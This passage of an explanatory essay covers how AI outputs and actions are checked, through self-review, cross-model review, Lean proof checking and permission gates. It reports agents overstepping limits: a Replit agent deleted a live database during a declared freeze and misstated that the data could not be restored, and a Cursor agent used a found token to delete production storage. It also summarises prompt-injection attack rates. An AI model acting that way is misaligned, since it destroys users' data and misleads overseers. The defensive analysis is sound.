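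All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, if a judge accepted 60 percent of other models' wrong answers, it would accept 78 to 93 percent of its own.

When the models reviewed only their own answers, they accepted 71 percent of the wrong ones on average. They did not need to recognise their own writing for this to happen. When a model that had answered wrongly tried the question again without seeing its first answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time. Medical images are probably a hard case, since Jin and colleagues found that models accepted a smaller share of wrong answers about general images.

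Studies that do not adjust for the difficulty of the errors are harder to interpret. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models judge one another's reasoning about sound recordings. Of the six models that both wrote and judged the reasoning, four did worse on their own work and two did better. The strongest of the six had the largest deficits, but strong models may also make subtler mistakes. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected a smaller share of the errors in its own mathematical solutions than in any other model's. GPT-5 also detected the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors seem to have been hard for both models to spot.

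### A review by a different model

A different model can find errors that a second review by the same model misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 pieces of work and added OpenAI and Google models as reviewers. All the reviewers were supposed to receive only the finished work. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7 percent), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7 percent), a statistically significant difference.

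This does not show that diversity caused the gain. On the 29 pieces with complete records, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring could also have favoured it, because the software compared reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

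Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their results had been independent, they would have found about 96 between them, but they found only 85. Some of this overlap could come from errors that any reviewer would find hard. Either way, a second review removes fewer errors than it would if the results were independent.

A different model can also be too weak to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored 24 to 27 percent, no better than Claude's single review of its own work. The material also seemed to matter, since reviewers from other companies did better on tutorials and Claude's fresh session did better on code, but Song did not test these differences for significance. The outside reviewers also made mistakes, such as claiming that a real tool or feature did not exist.

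The checker's ability matters even more on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* tested 29 checkers on 200 solutions to recent competition problems. The weaker checkers approved almost everything. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 caught about 14 percent of the wrong steps and accepted 98 percent of the right ones. GPT-5 judged at least 78 percent of each kind correctly. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally better at checking them, so a checker from an unrelated model family may add little if it can't follow the solution.

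### Panels and group pressure

A panel takes the fewest resources to form when all its votes come from one model. In *Hard2Verify*, a majority vote among up to 16 quick reviews by gpt-oss-20B was no better than a single review, but letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a measure that requires it to recognise both right and wrong steps.

Debate can also lead a model to abandon a right answer when others disagree. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), Hu asked models multiple-choice questions, showed them how a panel of peers had answered, and let them answer again. When asked why an ice cube melts in a hand, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. After three peers all chose the reverse, it switched to their answer.

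Whole groups tended to stay mostly right or mostly wrong, as they had started. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71 to 100 percent of the time, compared with at most 32 percent for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups of different models were 60 to 66 percent accurate, while their best member alone scored 71 to 77 percent.

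A filter that blocks harmful changes and keeps helpful ones would have to tell right first answers from wrong ones, because a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Hu tested signals such as the models' confidence and internal activations. The best signals ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 64 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model and test, compared with 50 percent by chance.

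Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers all agreed on a wrong answer as when the peers disagreed. This is a reason to collect each model's answer before it sees the others', as a simple vote does. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, a vote among independent answers also beat a debate.

Most of Hu's models were small, and they saw only their peers' answers and sometimes confidence, not arguments. A peer that points out a specific faulty step gives the others something to check, so these results are weak evidence about debates in which models exchange reasons.

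### New information against another opinion

Different evidence can also make a checker more independent. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that grade their past answers and store them for reuse. If an agent gives a wrong answer a good grade, it may later treat that answer as a successful example. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31 percent of its own wrong answers to factual questions.

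The researchers used several additional graders to adjust the stored grades. Before these adjustments, the correlation between grades and correctness was 0.22, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Second grader | Its own correlation with correctness | Stored grades after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to be adversarial | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.27 |
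| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The panel of three did worse than its strongest member. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21 percent of the time.

Asadolahi and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. The second grader's errors had a correlation with the original errors of 0.31 when the second grader was GPT-5.4 and 0.05 when it was the retrieval check. However, this measure can show a correlation even when the graders share no blind spot. It defines each error as the grade minus the true value, so both errors contain the same true value. If half the answers are right and two graders grade at random by tossing coins, their errors will have a correlation of 0.5. The weak relation between the judges' grades and the true values is better evidence against the judges than the correlation between errors.

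The test was well suited to retrieval, because a judge without documents can check an obscure fact only against its memory. To check a mathematical proof, a capable judge may need only the proof itself. The benefit was also smaller in a working agent that wrote database queries, where a correction method that used no answer key raised accuracy from 54.0 to 56.9 percent.

### What the impossibility arguments prove

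Two mathematical results can look like proofs that a model cannot be a useful checker. Both are narrower than that.

Brilliant considers a generator's output G, its correctness T (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and a checker's verdict S. A fourth variable, Z, describes the shared blind spot by recording which kind of case the model family faces, such as one it systematically gets wrong. I(T; S | G) is the information that S gives about T when G is already known. It is zero if S adds nothing, and it cannot be negative.

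The key assumption is that once G and Z are known, the verdict contains no further information about correctness:

I(T; S | G, Z) = 0.

The chain rule of information theory splits the information that S and Z jointly give about T in two ways:

I(T; S, Z | G) = I(T; Z | G) + I(T; S | G, Z)

I(T; S, Z | G) = I(T; S | G) + I(T; Z | G, S).

By the assumption, the last term of the first line is zero, so the joint information equals I(T; Z | G). The last term of the second line is at least zero, so the joint information is at least I(T; S | G). Together these give

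I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G).

The verdict therefore cannot tell us more about correctness than the blind-spot variable does.

Brilliant does not claim a general impossibility, partly because the assumption may be false. A checker sees both the question and the answer, and may learn something from the question that Z does not contain, for example by adding the numbers in reverse order to check the running total. The assumption also does not cover proof checkers or program tests.

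The upper limit may also be too high to matter. If we define Z as "whether the answer is right", the assumption holds automatically, but the limit then equals all the information about correctness. To draw a pessimistic conclusion, researchers would have to define the blind spot in advance, perhaps with a fixed list of error types, and show that it reveals little about which answers are right. Brilliant has not done this for a real model.

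A checker's verdict is useful when the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but the benefit can be small. Suppose 90 percent of answers are right, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 70 percent of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.07), or about 92 percent, which is only two points higher than before the check.

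Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that without correct answers to compare with, no method can guarantee a good estimate of a model's calibration error, even if it uses another model as the judge. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80 percent of the answers to which it gives 80 percent confidence.

The proof compares two situations in which the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy in the first, while in the second the gap between them is as large as the theorem's conditions allow, which can be 1. A method without access to the correct answers receives the same data in both situations, so it must return the same estimate of the gap. When the gap in the second situation is 1, that estimate is wrong by at least one half in one of the two.

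This worst-case limit applies to estimating an average and does not prevent a checker from detecting individual mistakes. A reviewer can notice that 85 + 26 is not 101 without knowing how well calibrated the model is. In Wang's own tests on a large set of exam questions, all three models' confidence was positively related to their accuracy.

Wang extends the argument to model judges and hallucination detection, and concludes that self-reported hallucination rates contain no information. But the proof requires the judge's observations to be identical whether the answers are right or wrong. A judge that can solve some of the problems violates this condition, because its own solutions will tend to agree with right answers and disagree with wrong ones.

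Labelled answers are still needed to measure how many errors a generator and a checker share, and more are needed as the generator improves. If the generator is wrong 1 percent of the time, 1,000 labelled answers will contain only about ten errors, too few to estimate accurately what fraction of them the checker misses.

### When checking is easier than generating

The main reply to these arguments is that checking can be easier than generating, as it was when models reviewed their own answers to logic puzzles. But as Jin and colleagues point out, a model that checks an answer about a medical image may have to interpret the image it misread the first time.

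They tried to turn the second task into something more like the first. Their method, MirageCheck, uses the same model in separate sessions:

1. When the model has accepted an answer, a fresh session answers the question again without seeing it. If the answers differ, the model writes a narrow question about the image that would distinguish them.
2. Another session sees the image and the narrow question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
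3. The model compares the recorded observation with both answers, in random order. The original answer stands only if the observation supports it.

For example, if one answer placed a shadow in the left lung and the other placed it in the right, the narrow question would be which side the shadow is on. The new answer does not count as a vote against the old one, and only helps to find a point of disagreement that can be checked against the image.

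In a trial of this idea, the narrow questions overturned 23.9 percent of the wrong answers that the models had accepted and 12.1 percent of the right ones. The full method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often, on average, than the best alternative that judged without seeing the proposed answer. A more specific question can therefore make a model better at checking its own work without new weights or outside facts, though about three quarters of the wrongly accepted answers in this trial were not overturned.

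## Checking outputs with tests, rules and proof checkers

A program that recomputes the running total and withholds a wrong answer is a sound checker, meaning that it never accepts an output that violates the property it tests. Unlike a second model, it cannot share the first model's tendency to miss certain errors.

Soundness guarantees only that accepted outputs have the property being checked. A program that tests whether the total is a whole number is also sound, and it accepts 174. A checker is therefore more useful when the property it tests covers more of what the user wants.

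### Formats and rules

The weakest checks test only the answer's format. For example, other software that reads the answer may need it in the form {"total": 184}, with a whole number after the colon.

Grammar-constrained decoding enforces a required format during generation. Before picking each token, the software finds which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For example, if the value of "total" must be a number, only a space or the start of a number can follow `{"total":`. If the model finishes within its length limit, the output will have the required format.

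The model can still write 174. The constraint can also hide the model's uncertainty. If the model would most probably have written "I am not sure" but the format doesn't allow that reply, the software picks a number instead. Developers can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as a value.

A format validator inspects the output after the model has finished and rejects it if something is missing or malformed. It can also test relations that are hard to express in a grammar, such as whether a booking ends after it begins.

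Rules and database lookups compare the output with facts. Before a refund goes through, a program can confirm that the order exists, the customer paid for it, and the refund is no larger than the payment. These checks guarantee that the request agrees with the records and the written rules, but the records may be out of date and the rules may be incomplete. For example, if no rule requires the customer to have returned the goods, a request can pass every check even though the company should refuse it.

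### Tests and types

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing shows only that the program gave the expected results on the inputs tested, so a leap-year program that is wrong about 1900 can still pass tests on 2023, 2024 and 2025.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval's 164 programming tasks about eightyfold to measure how many errors the original tests missed. GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, so about 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests, or one in seven, were wrong. This is a minimum, because the larger test suite could have missed errors too.

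A type checker examines code without running it. For the leap-year program, it might confirm that the input is always a whole number and the result is always true or false. This guarantee holds for every possible input, which no finite set of tests can establish, but it is much weaker than a guarantee of correct answers, since a program that answers "true" for every year would pass. Many languages also let programmers turn off the check for parts of the code, and the guarantee doesn't cover those parts.

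### Proofs

A proof checker can verify all of a program's intended behaviour on every input. Lean, the best-known proof checker among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing statements and proofs. A statement about the leap-year program might be that, for every year, it returns "true" exactly when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or is divisible by 400. Once Lean accepts a proof of this statement, no year can be an exception to it.

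Lean checks proofs with a powerful form of type checking. A theorem's statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. Lecture notes from MIT explain that a component called the kernel checks that the two match, and that it is the only part of the system people have to trust. The notes class everything else, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". The result of the check therefore doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a mathematician or from a model that fails 99 times in 100.

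Proof checking can still fail. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add axioms that assume what they should prove, so a gate has to reject both. The kernel is also a program, and Xena, a project that teaches Lean to mathematicians, mentions in its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug.

Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the post's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile. He eventually compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

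### Many attempts and one checker

A checker that only accepts or rejects can make an unreliable model useful, because the model can try again. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability q, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, this is the chance that the system returns a right answer. If no attempt is right, the system returns nothing. With q at 10 percent, the system returns a right answer 79 percent of the time with 15 attempts and 93 percent with 25.

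When q is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. This matters because a model's average success rate usually covers both problems it sometimes solves and problems it never solves. Suppose q is 20 percent on half the problems and zero on the rest. The average is again 10 percent, but the model solves only 48 percent of the problems within 15 attempts, and it can't solve more than 50 percent with any number of attempts.

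In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define "coverage" as the chance that at least one attempt is right. A system's success rate is its coverage multiplied by its efficiency at turning that coverage into a right final answer. They give the models that propose solutions different roles, such as a sceptic and a minimalist, so that the attempts are less likely to fail together.

Retrying becomes risky when the checker accepts some wrong answers, because each extra attempt is another chance for one to pass. Let a be the probability that a wrong answer passes. On a problem the model never solves, every attempt is wrong, and the chance that at least one passes within n attempts is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If a is 5 percent, that chance is 72 percent after 25 attempts.

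On a problem the model can solve, the first accepted answer is right with probability

q / (q + a(1 − q)),

assuming again that the checker accepts every right answer. With a at 5 percent, this is 69 percent when q is 10 percent, but only 17 percent when q is 1 percent. The same test suite can be adequate for easy problems and nearly worthless for hard ones.

### Detailed feedback compared with another try

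A checker can also tell the model what was wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether this is better than simply asking again. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle from the experiments with failed drafts.
- Graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
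- Blocksworld, where it must plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same planning problems by renaming the objects and actions.

GPT-4 checked its own answers in some conditions, and a program checked them in others, reporting either that an answer was wrong or what its first error was. Both kinds of loop kept all earlier answers in the context and ran for up to 15 rounds. In the resampling conditions, GPT-4 received only the original question each time, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

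| Problem | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says "wrong" | Program gives first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-checking made three of the four results worse. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the loop discarded those and usually ended on a wrong one. GPT-4 judged Game of 24 expressions more accurately, but it still accepted 10.4 percent of the wrong ones and only 79.3 percent of the correct ones. At those rates and a starting accuracy of 5 percent, 1,000 attempts would include 50 correct answers, of which GPT-4 would accept about 40, and 950 wrong answers, of which it would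 accept about 99.

Accuracy rose on every kind of problem when the program checked the answers. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt does not grow with each round. Without the program, a majority vote among 15 answers scored only 6 percent on Game of 24 and 14 percent on graph colouring, even though the right answer was often among the 15.

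The conclusion does not hold for Blocksworld. Telling the model the first error in its plan brought accuracy to 87 percent, 15 points higher than 25 fresh attempts did, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance with 100 problems. An error message such as "this block has another on top of it" identifies an obstacle the next plan can remove, whereas a failed expression in Game of 24 gives the model little help in choosing the next one. Newer models also use exact feedback far better than GPT-4 did here.

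The Blocksworld problems also varied in difficulty for GPT-4. With a 40 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved more than 99 percent of them within 15 attempts. It solved 68 percent, and ten more attempts raised that to 72 percent. For many of the remaining problems, its chance of success on each attempt was probably close to zero.

Stechly and colleagues present these results as support for LLM-Modulo, the design from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* in which outside critics decide whether to accept a model's plan. The system sends any objections back to the model. In practical applications, Stechly and colleagues expect each critic to check only the criteria it has access to, and the system to accept a plan only when all the critics agree. For a business trip, one program might check that the connections are possible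 and another that the total is within budget. The guarantee covers only what the critics test, so if none of them checks visa requirements, the system can accept a trip for which the traveller lacks the necessary visa.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included some proofs that a program had checked and others that nothing outside the model had been shown to guarantee. The company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and it published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent.

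About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science results, quotes the release notes' warning about the others: "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. If someone had tried to formalise the argument as written, Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that needed the wrong sign.

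OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. A company spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence that the formalised papers are safer. They all stem from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a randomly placed error would probably have been in one of those anyway. The reason to trust the formalised results is how the kernel checks proofs.

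They do show how an error in one unchecked result can carry into others. Another manuscript in the release gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody outside had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. An error in either would carry into this proof, just as the wrong total on line 2 carries into the lines below it.

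A formal proof stops that kind of spread. The model also proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, and four others in the release cite it. Its Lean version states the theorem in nine lines, using a standard definition of the function, and an outsider has replicated the check. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can study those nine lines instead of the 199 pages, because Lean's kernel checks the proof.

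### What the release shows about generation without a checker

The manuscripts without Lean code also provide evidence, much of it in the model's favour. Seven specialists in formal proof write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". A long informal proof contains hundreds of steps, and no program checks them for errors. Yet five weeks after the release, Xena had counted only three withdrawals, under 1 percent of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. If errors accumulated as inevitably as LeCun's calculation suggests, there should be almost no such papers.

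The true share of faulty papers is probably higher than 1 percent, because errors take time to find. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". The model can produce a result in the equivalent of a few hours, but a specialist may need much longer to read it.

These papers are also a selection, since the release leaves out about 3,600 problems that the model attempted. The totals do not show what happened to those problems. The model may have reported that it had no proof, which would be good evidence of self-correction. Or it may have written thousands of faulty proofs that people or programs then discarded, which would be generate-and-test with a checker that outsiders cannot inspect.

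### When the formal statement says something else

Lean can verify that a proof matches a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a mathematician: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would become apparent, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally added a condition that no number can satisfy, the statement would be true because it applied to no numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

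Lean code may also prove a weaker result than the paper claims. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with code, Xena estimates that about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, a weaker result that Xena still calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "has Lean code" could easily assume so. Xena found no reason to expect the remaining formalisations to fail, but adds that people had not yet carried out all the necessary tests.

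An expert can usually compare two statements quickly, as with the nine lines about the zeta function, but the comparison is much harder when the theorem uses concepts that Lean's main library, Mathlib, does not yet contain. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of supporting code. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. Around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library determine what the theorem means. The Xena post reports that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked the crucial definitions carefully.

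He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right, because if a definition had accidentally left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof could exist. The proof is weaker evidence that a definition isn't too broad, since a list that admitted every group by mistake would be very easy to prove complete.

### When the paper's proof is not the one that passed

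Even when a theorem is correctly stated and formally proved, the written argument for it may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked the model to put this argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

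The model had corrected the error when translating the text into Lean, but the error remained in the original. Anyone who used the Lean file to check the original text would wrongly conclude that it was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem uses a different argument that needs five, so it proves less than the paper states. They object to treating the Lean code as a review of the paper, because other mathematicians may want to reuse a lemma in the form the paper gives, and Lean has not checked that form. They accept that the code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

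They also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code, and a model can help. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mismatch in the lemma, it traced the four and the five derivatives to specific lines in under four minutes.

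### Who writes the specification

A specification is the statement, rule or set of tests that an output has to satisfy. When the generating model writes it, as with the tests in Reflexion, the same misunderstanding can affect both the program and the check. A proof checker would make the result look even more convincing. If the model left the exception for years divisible by 100 out of both a leap-year program and its specification, Lean would accept a proof that the program follows the mistaken rule for every year.

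The Reflexion experiments also measured what share of the programs that passed such tests were wrong. On HumanEval, where the method raised GPT-4's success rate, the share was 1.4 percent. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, it was 16.3 percent, and the success rate fell from 80.1 to 77.1 percent. The loop was the same in both cases, but on MBPP it more often stopped at a wrong program because that program had passed the tests.

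A person can reduce this risk by writing the specification, or by reading it before the model starts work. Even then, a model can pass the tests without doing the task. Hidden tests make that harder, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

For many requests, nobody can write a complete specification. Stechly and colleagues left creative writing out of their study because it has no formal notion of correctness. Summarizing a meeting fairly and giving a friend good advice don't have one either. A program can confirm that the summary is under 200 words, names everyone who attended and gives the right date. But it has no rule for checking whether the summary omits the most important decision, so a person or another model has to judge that.

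## Enforcing limits on what an agent may do

People can often correct a mistake in a model's answer before using it, for example by changing a total from 174 to 184. But once an agent has paid out the wrong amount or deleted records, correcting the mistake in a later message doesn't reverse the payment or restore the data. A check on such an action has to run before it and be able to stop it.

### Instructions and permissions

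A developer can tell an agent "do not touch the production database", meaning the live one that customers depend on. This instruction becomes part of the model's context and makes some outputs less probable. The developer can instead give the agent a login that does not work on that database, so the database server rejects the agent's requests whatever the model writes.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". These safeguards all relied on the model following written instructions. The agent then told Lemkin he could not restore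 the data, but he tried and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was separating its development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. That limit does not depend on how the agent interprets a freeze.

A similar deletion took nine seconds in April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes how his company PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway.

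The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The example in the rule concerned a version-control tool, so it was unclear whether the rule covered storage volumes. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation.

Crane published the agent's "confession", which lists the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent broke them, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

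Crane writes that customers could not restrict tokens, but Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, though the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. In both accounts, nothing outside the model limited this token to its purpose. Railway later recovered all the data. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions made through the interface would be reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website.

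### When the input contains instructions

Nobody had tried to mislead the agents in these two cases, but an agent that reads email or web pages may encounter text written to mislead it. The user's request and the contents of an email reach the model as tokens in the same context, so the model may follow a sentence in the email that is phrased as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a failure to separate directives from data. Software can label the email as untrusted, but the model receives that label as more text and still has to judge which instructions to follow.

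Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add classifiers, which are separate models that look for suspicious content. Both help. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. The newer Claude Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

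Attack success rates vary widely between models and settings. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) tested a mixture of older and newer models and found that attacks compromised 19.6 percent of runs on average. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. Every model was compromised at least once, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

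A rate of 0.5 percent would be excellent for accidental errors, but an adversary can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability a, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. For a = 0.5 percent and n = 1,000, this probability is over 99 percent.

Real attacks on an agent are not independent of one another. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Independent attempts would have reached that rate after eight tries, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

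An average also reflects only the attacks tested, while an adversary looks for ones that work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) recorded no successful attacks on an unprotected GPT-5.5 in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, but they warn against reading this as immunity to attacks that adapt to the model. Simon Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

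### Restricting what the agent can reach

The simplest outside limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For the work at PocketOS, a developer would have:

1. listed the operations the agent needed, such as reading and changing the staging copy;
2. issued a token that allowed those operations and nothing else;
3. kept every broader token where the agent could not read it.

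The last step matters because the agent did not use a token that anyone had given it for the task.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested permission limits by inserting harmful tool calls directly, as if the model had already followed a malicious instruction. The permission gates stopped every attack. This result does not depend on the model's judgement, so it should also hold for a model that is easier to mislead.

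In a sandbox, the operating system lets an agent's programs use only certain files and network addresses. This contains a good deal of damage, but Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that it does not stop the agent from misusing what it is still allowed to use. For example, an agent that needs to send email can send confidential data by email. Sandboxes can also fail, as they did for the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

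### Checking each action before it happens

Because permissions are coarse, developers can add a policy gate, a program that allows or refuses each action the agent proposes. For example, if an agent has permission to issue refunds of any size, a gate can refuse those above 100 dollars.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, evaluated such a gate in simulated price negotiations. A language model acted as the seller and faced 50 difficult buyers, some of whom pressed for very low prices or private information. For every message from the seller:

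1. Software extracted the price and the type of action.
2. Fixed code applied five rules. For example, the price could not be below the seller's minimum, and the text could not mention credit cards or passwords.
3. A message that passed went to the buyer.
4. If a message failed, the software replaced it with a permitted one, such as an offer at the minimum price, and checked the replacement too.

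| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Deals without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Policy written in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Gate that only blocks | 0% | 60% |
| Gate that blocks and replaces | 0% | 94% |

Putting the policy in the prompt did not help, but the gate eliminated the violations. Some violations under the prompt may have happened because the model lacked information, not because it disobeyed. One rule capped the price at the buyer's maximum. The gate had access to that figure but did not reveal it to the seller when rejecting an offer, so a gate can enforce a limit that the model is not supposed to know.

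The count of zero violations covers only what the five rules describe. A second experiment used a seller prompt written to provoke violations, and a language model judged the messages against a broader policy. With fixed rules alone, 57.0 percent of negotiations with difficult buyers still contained a violation. The rules detected things like actual card numbers, so an agreement to accept payment outside the platform could pass.

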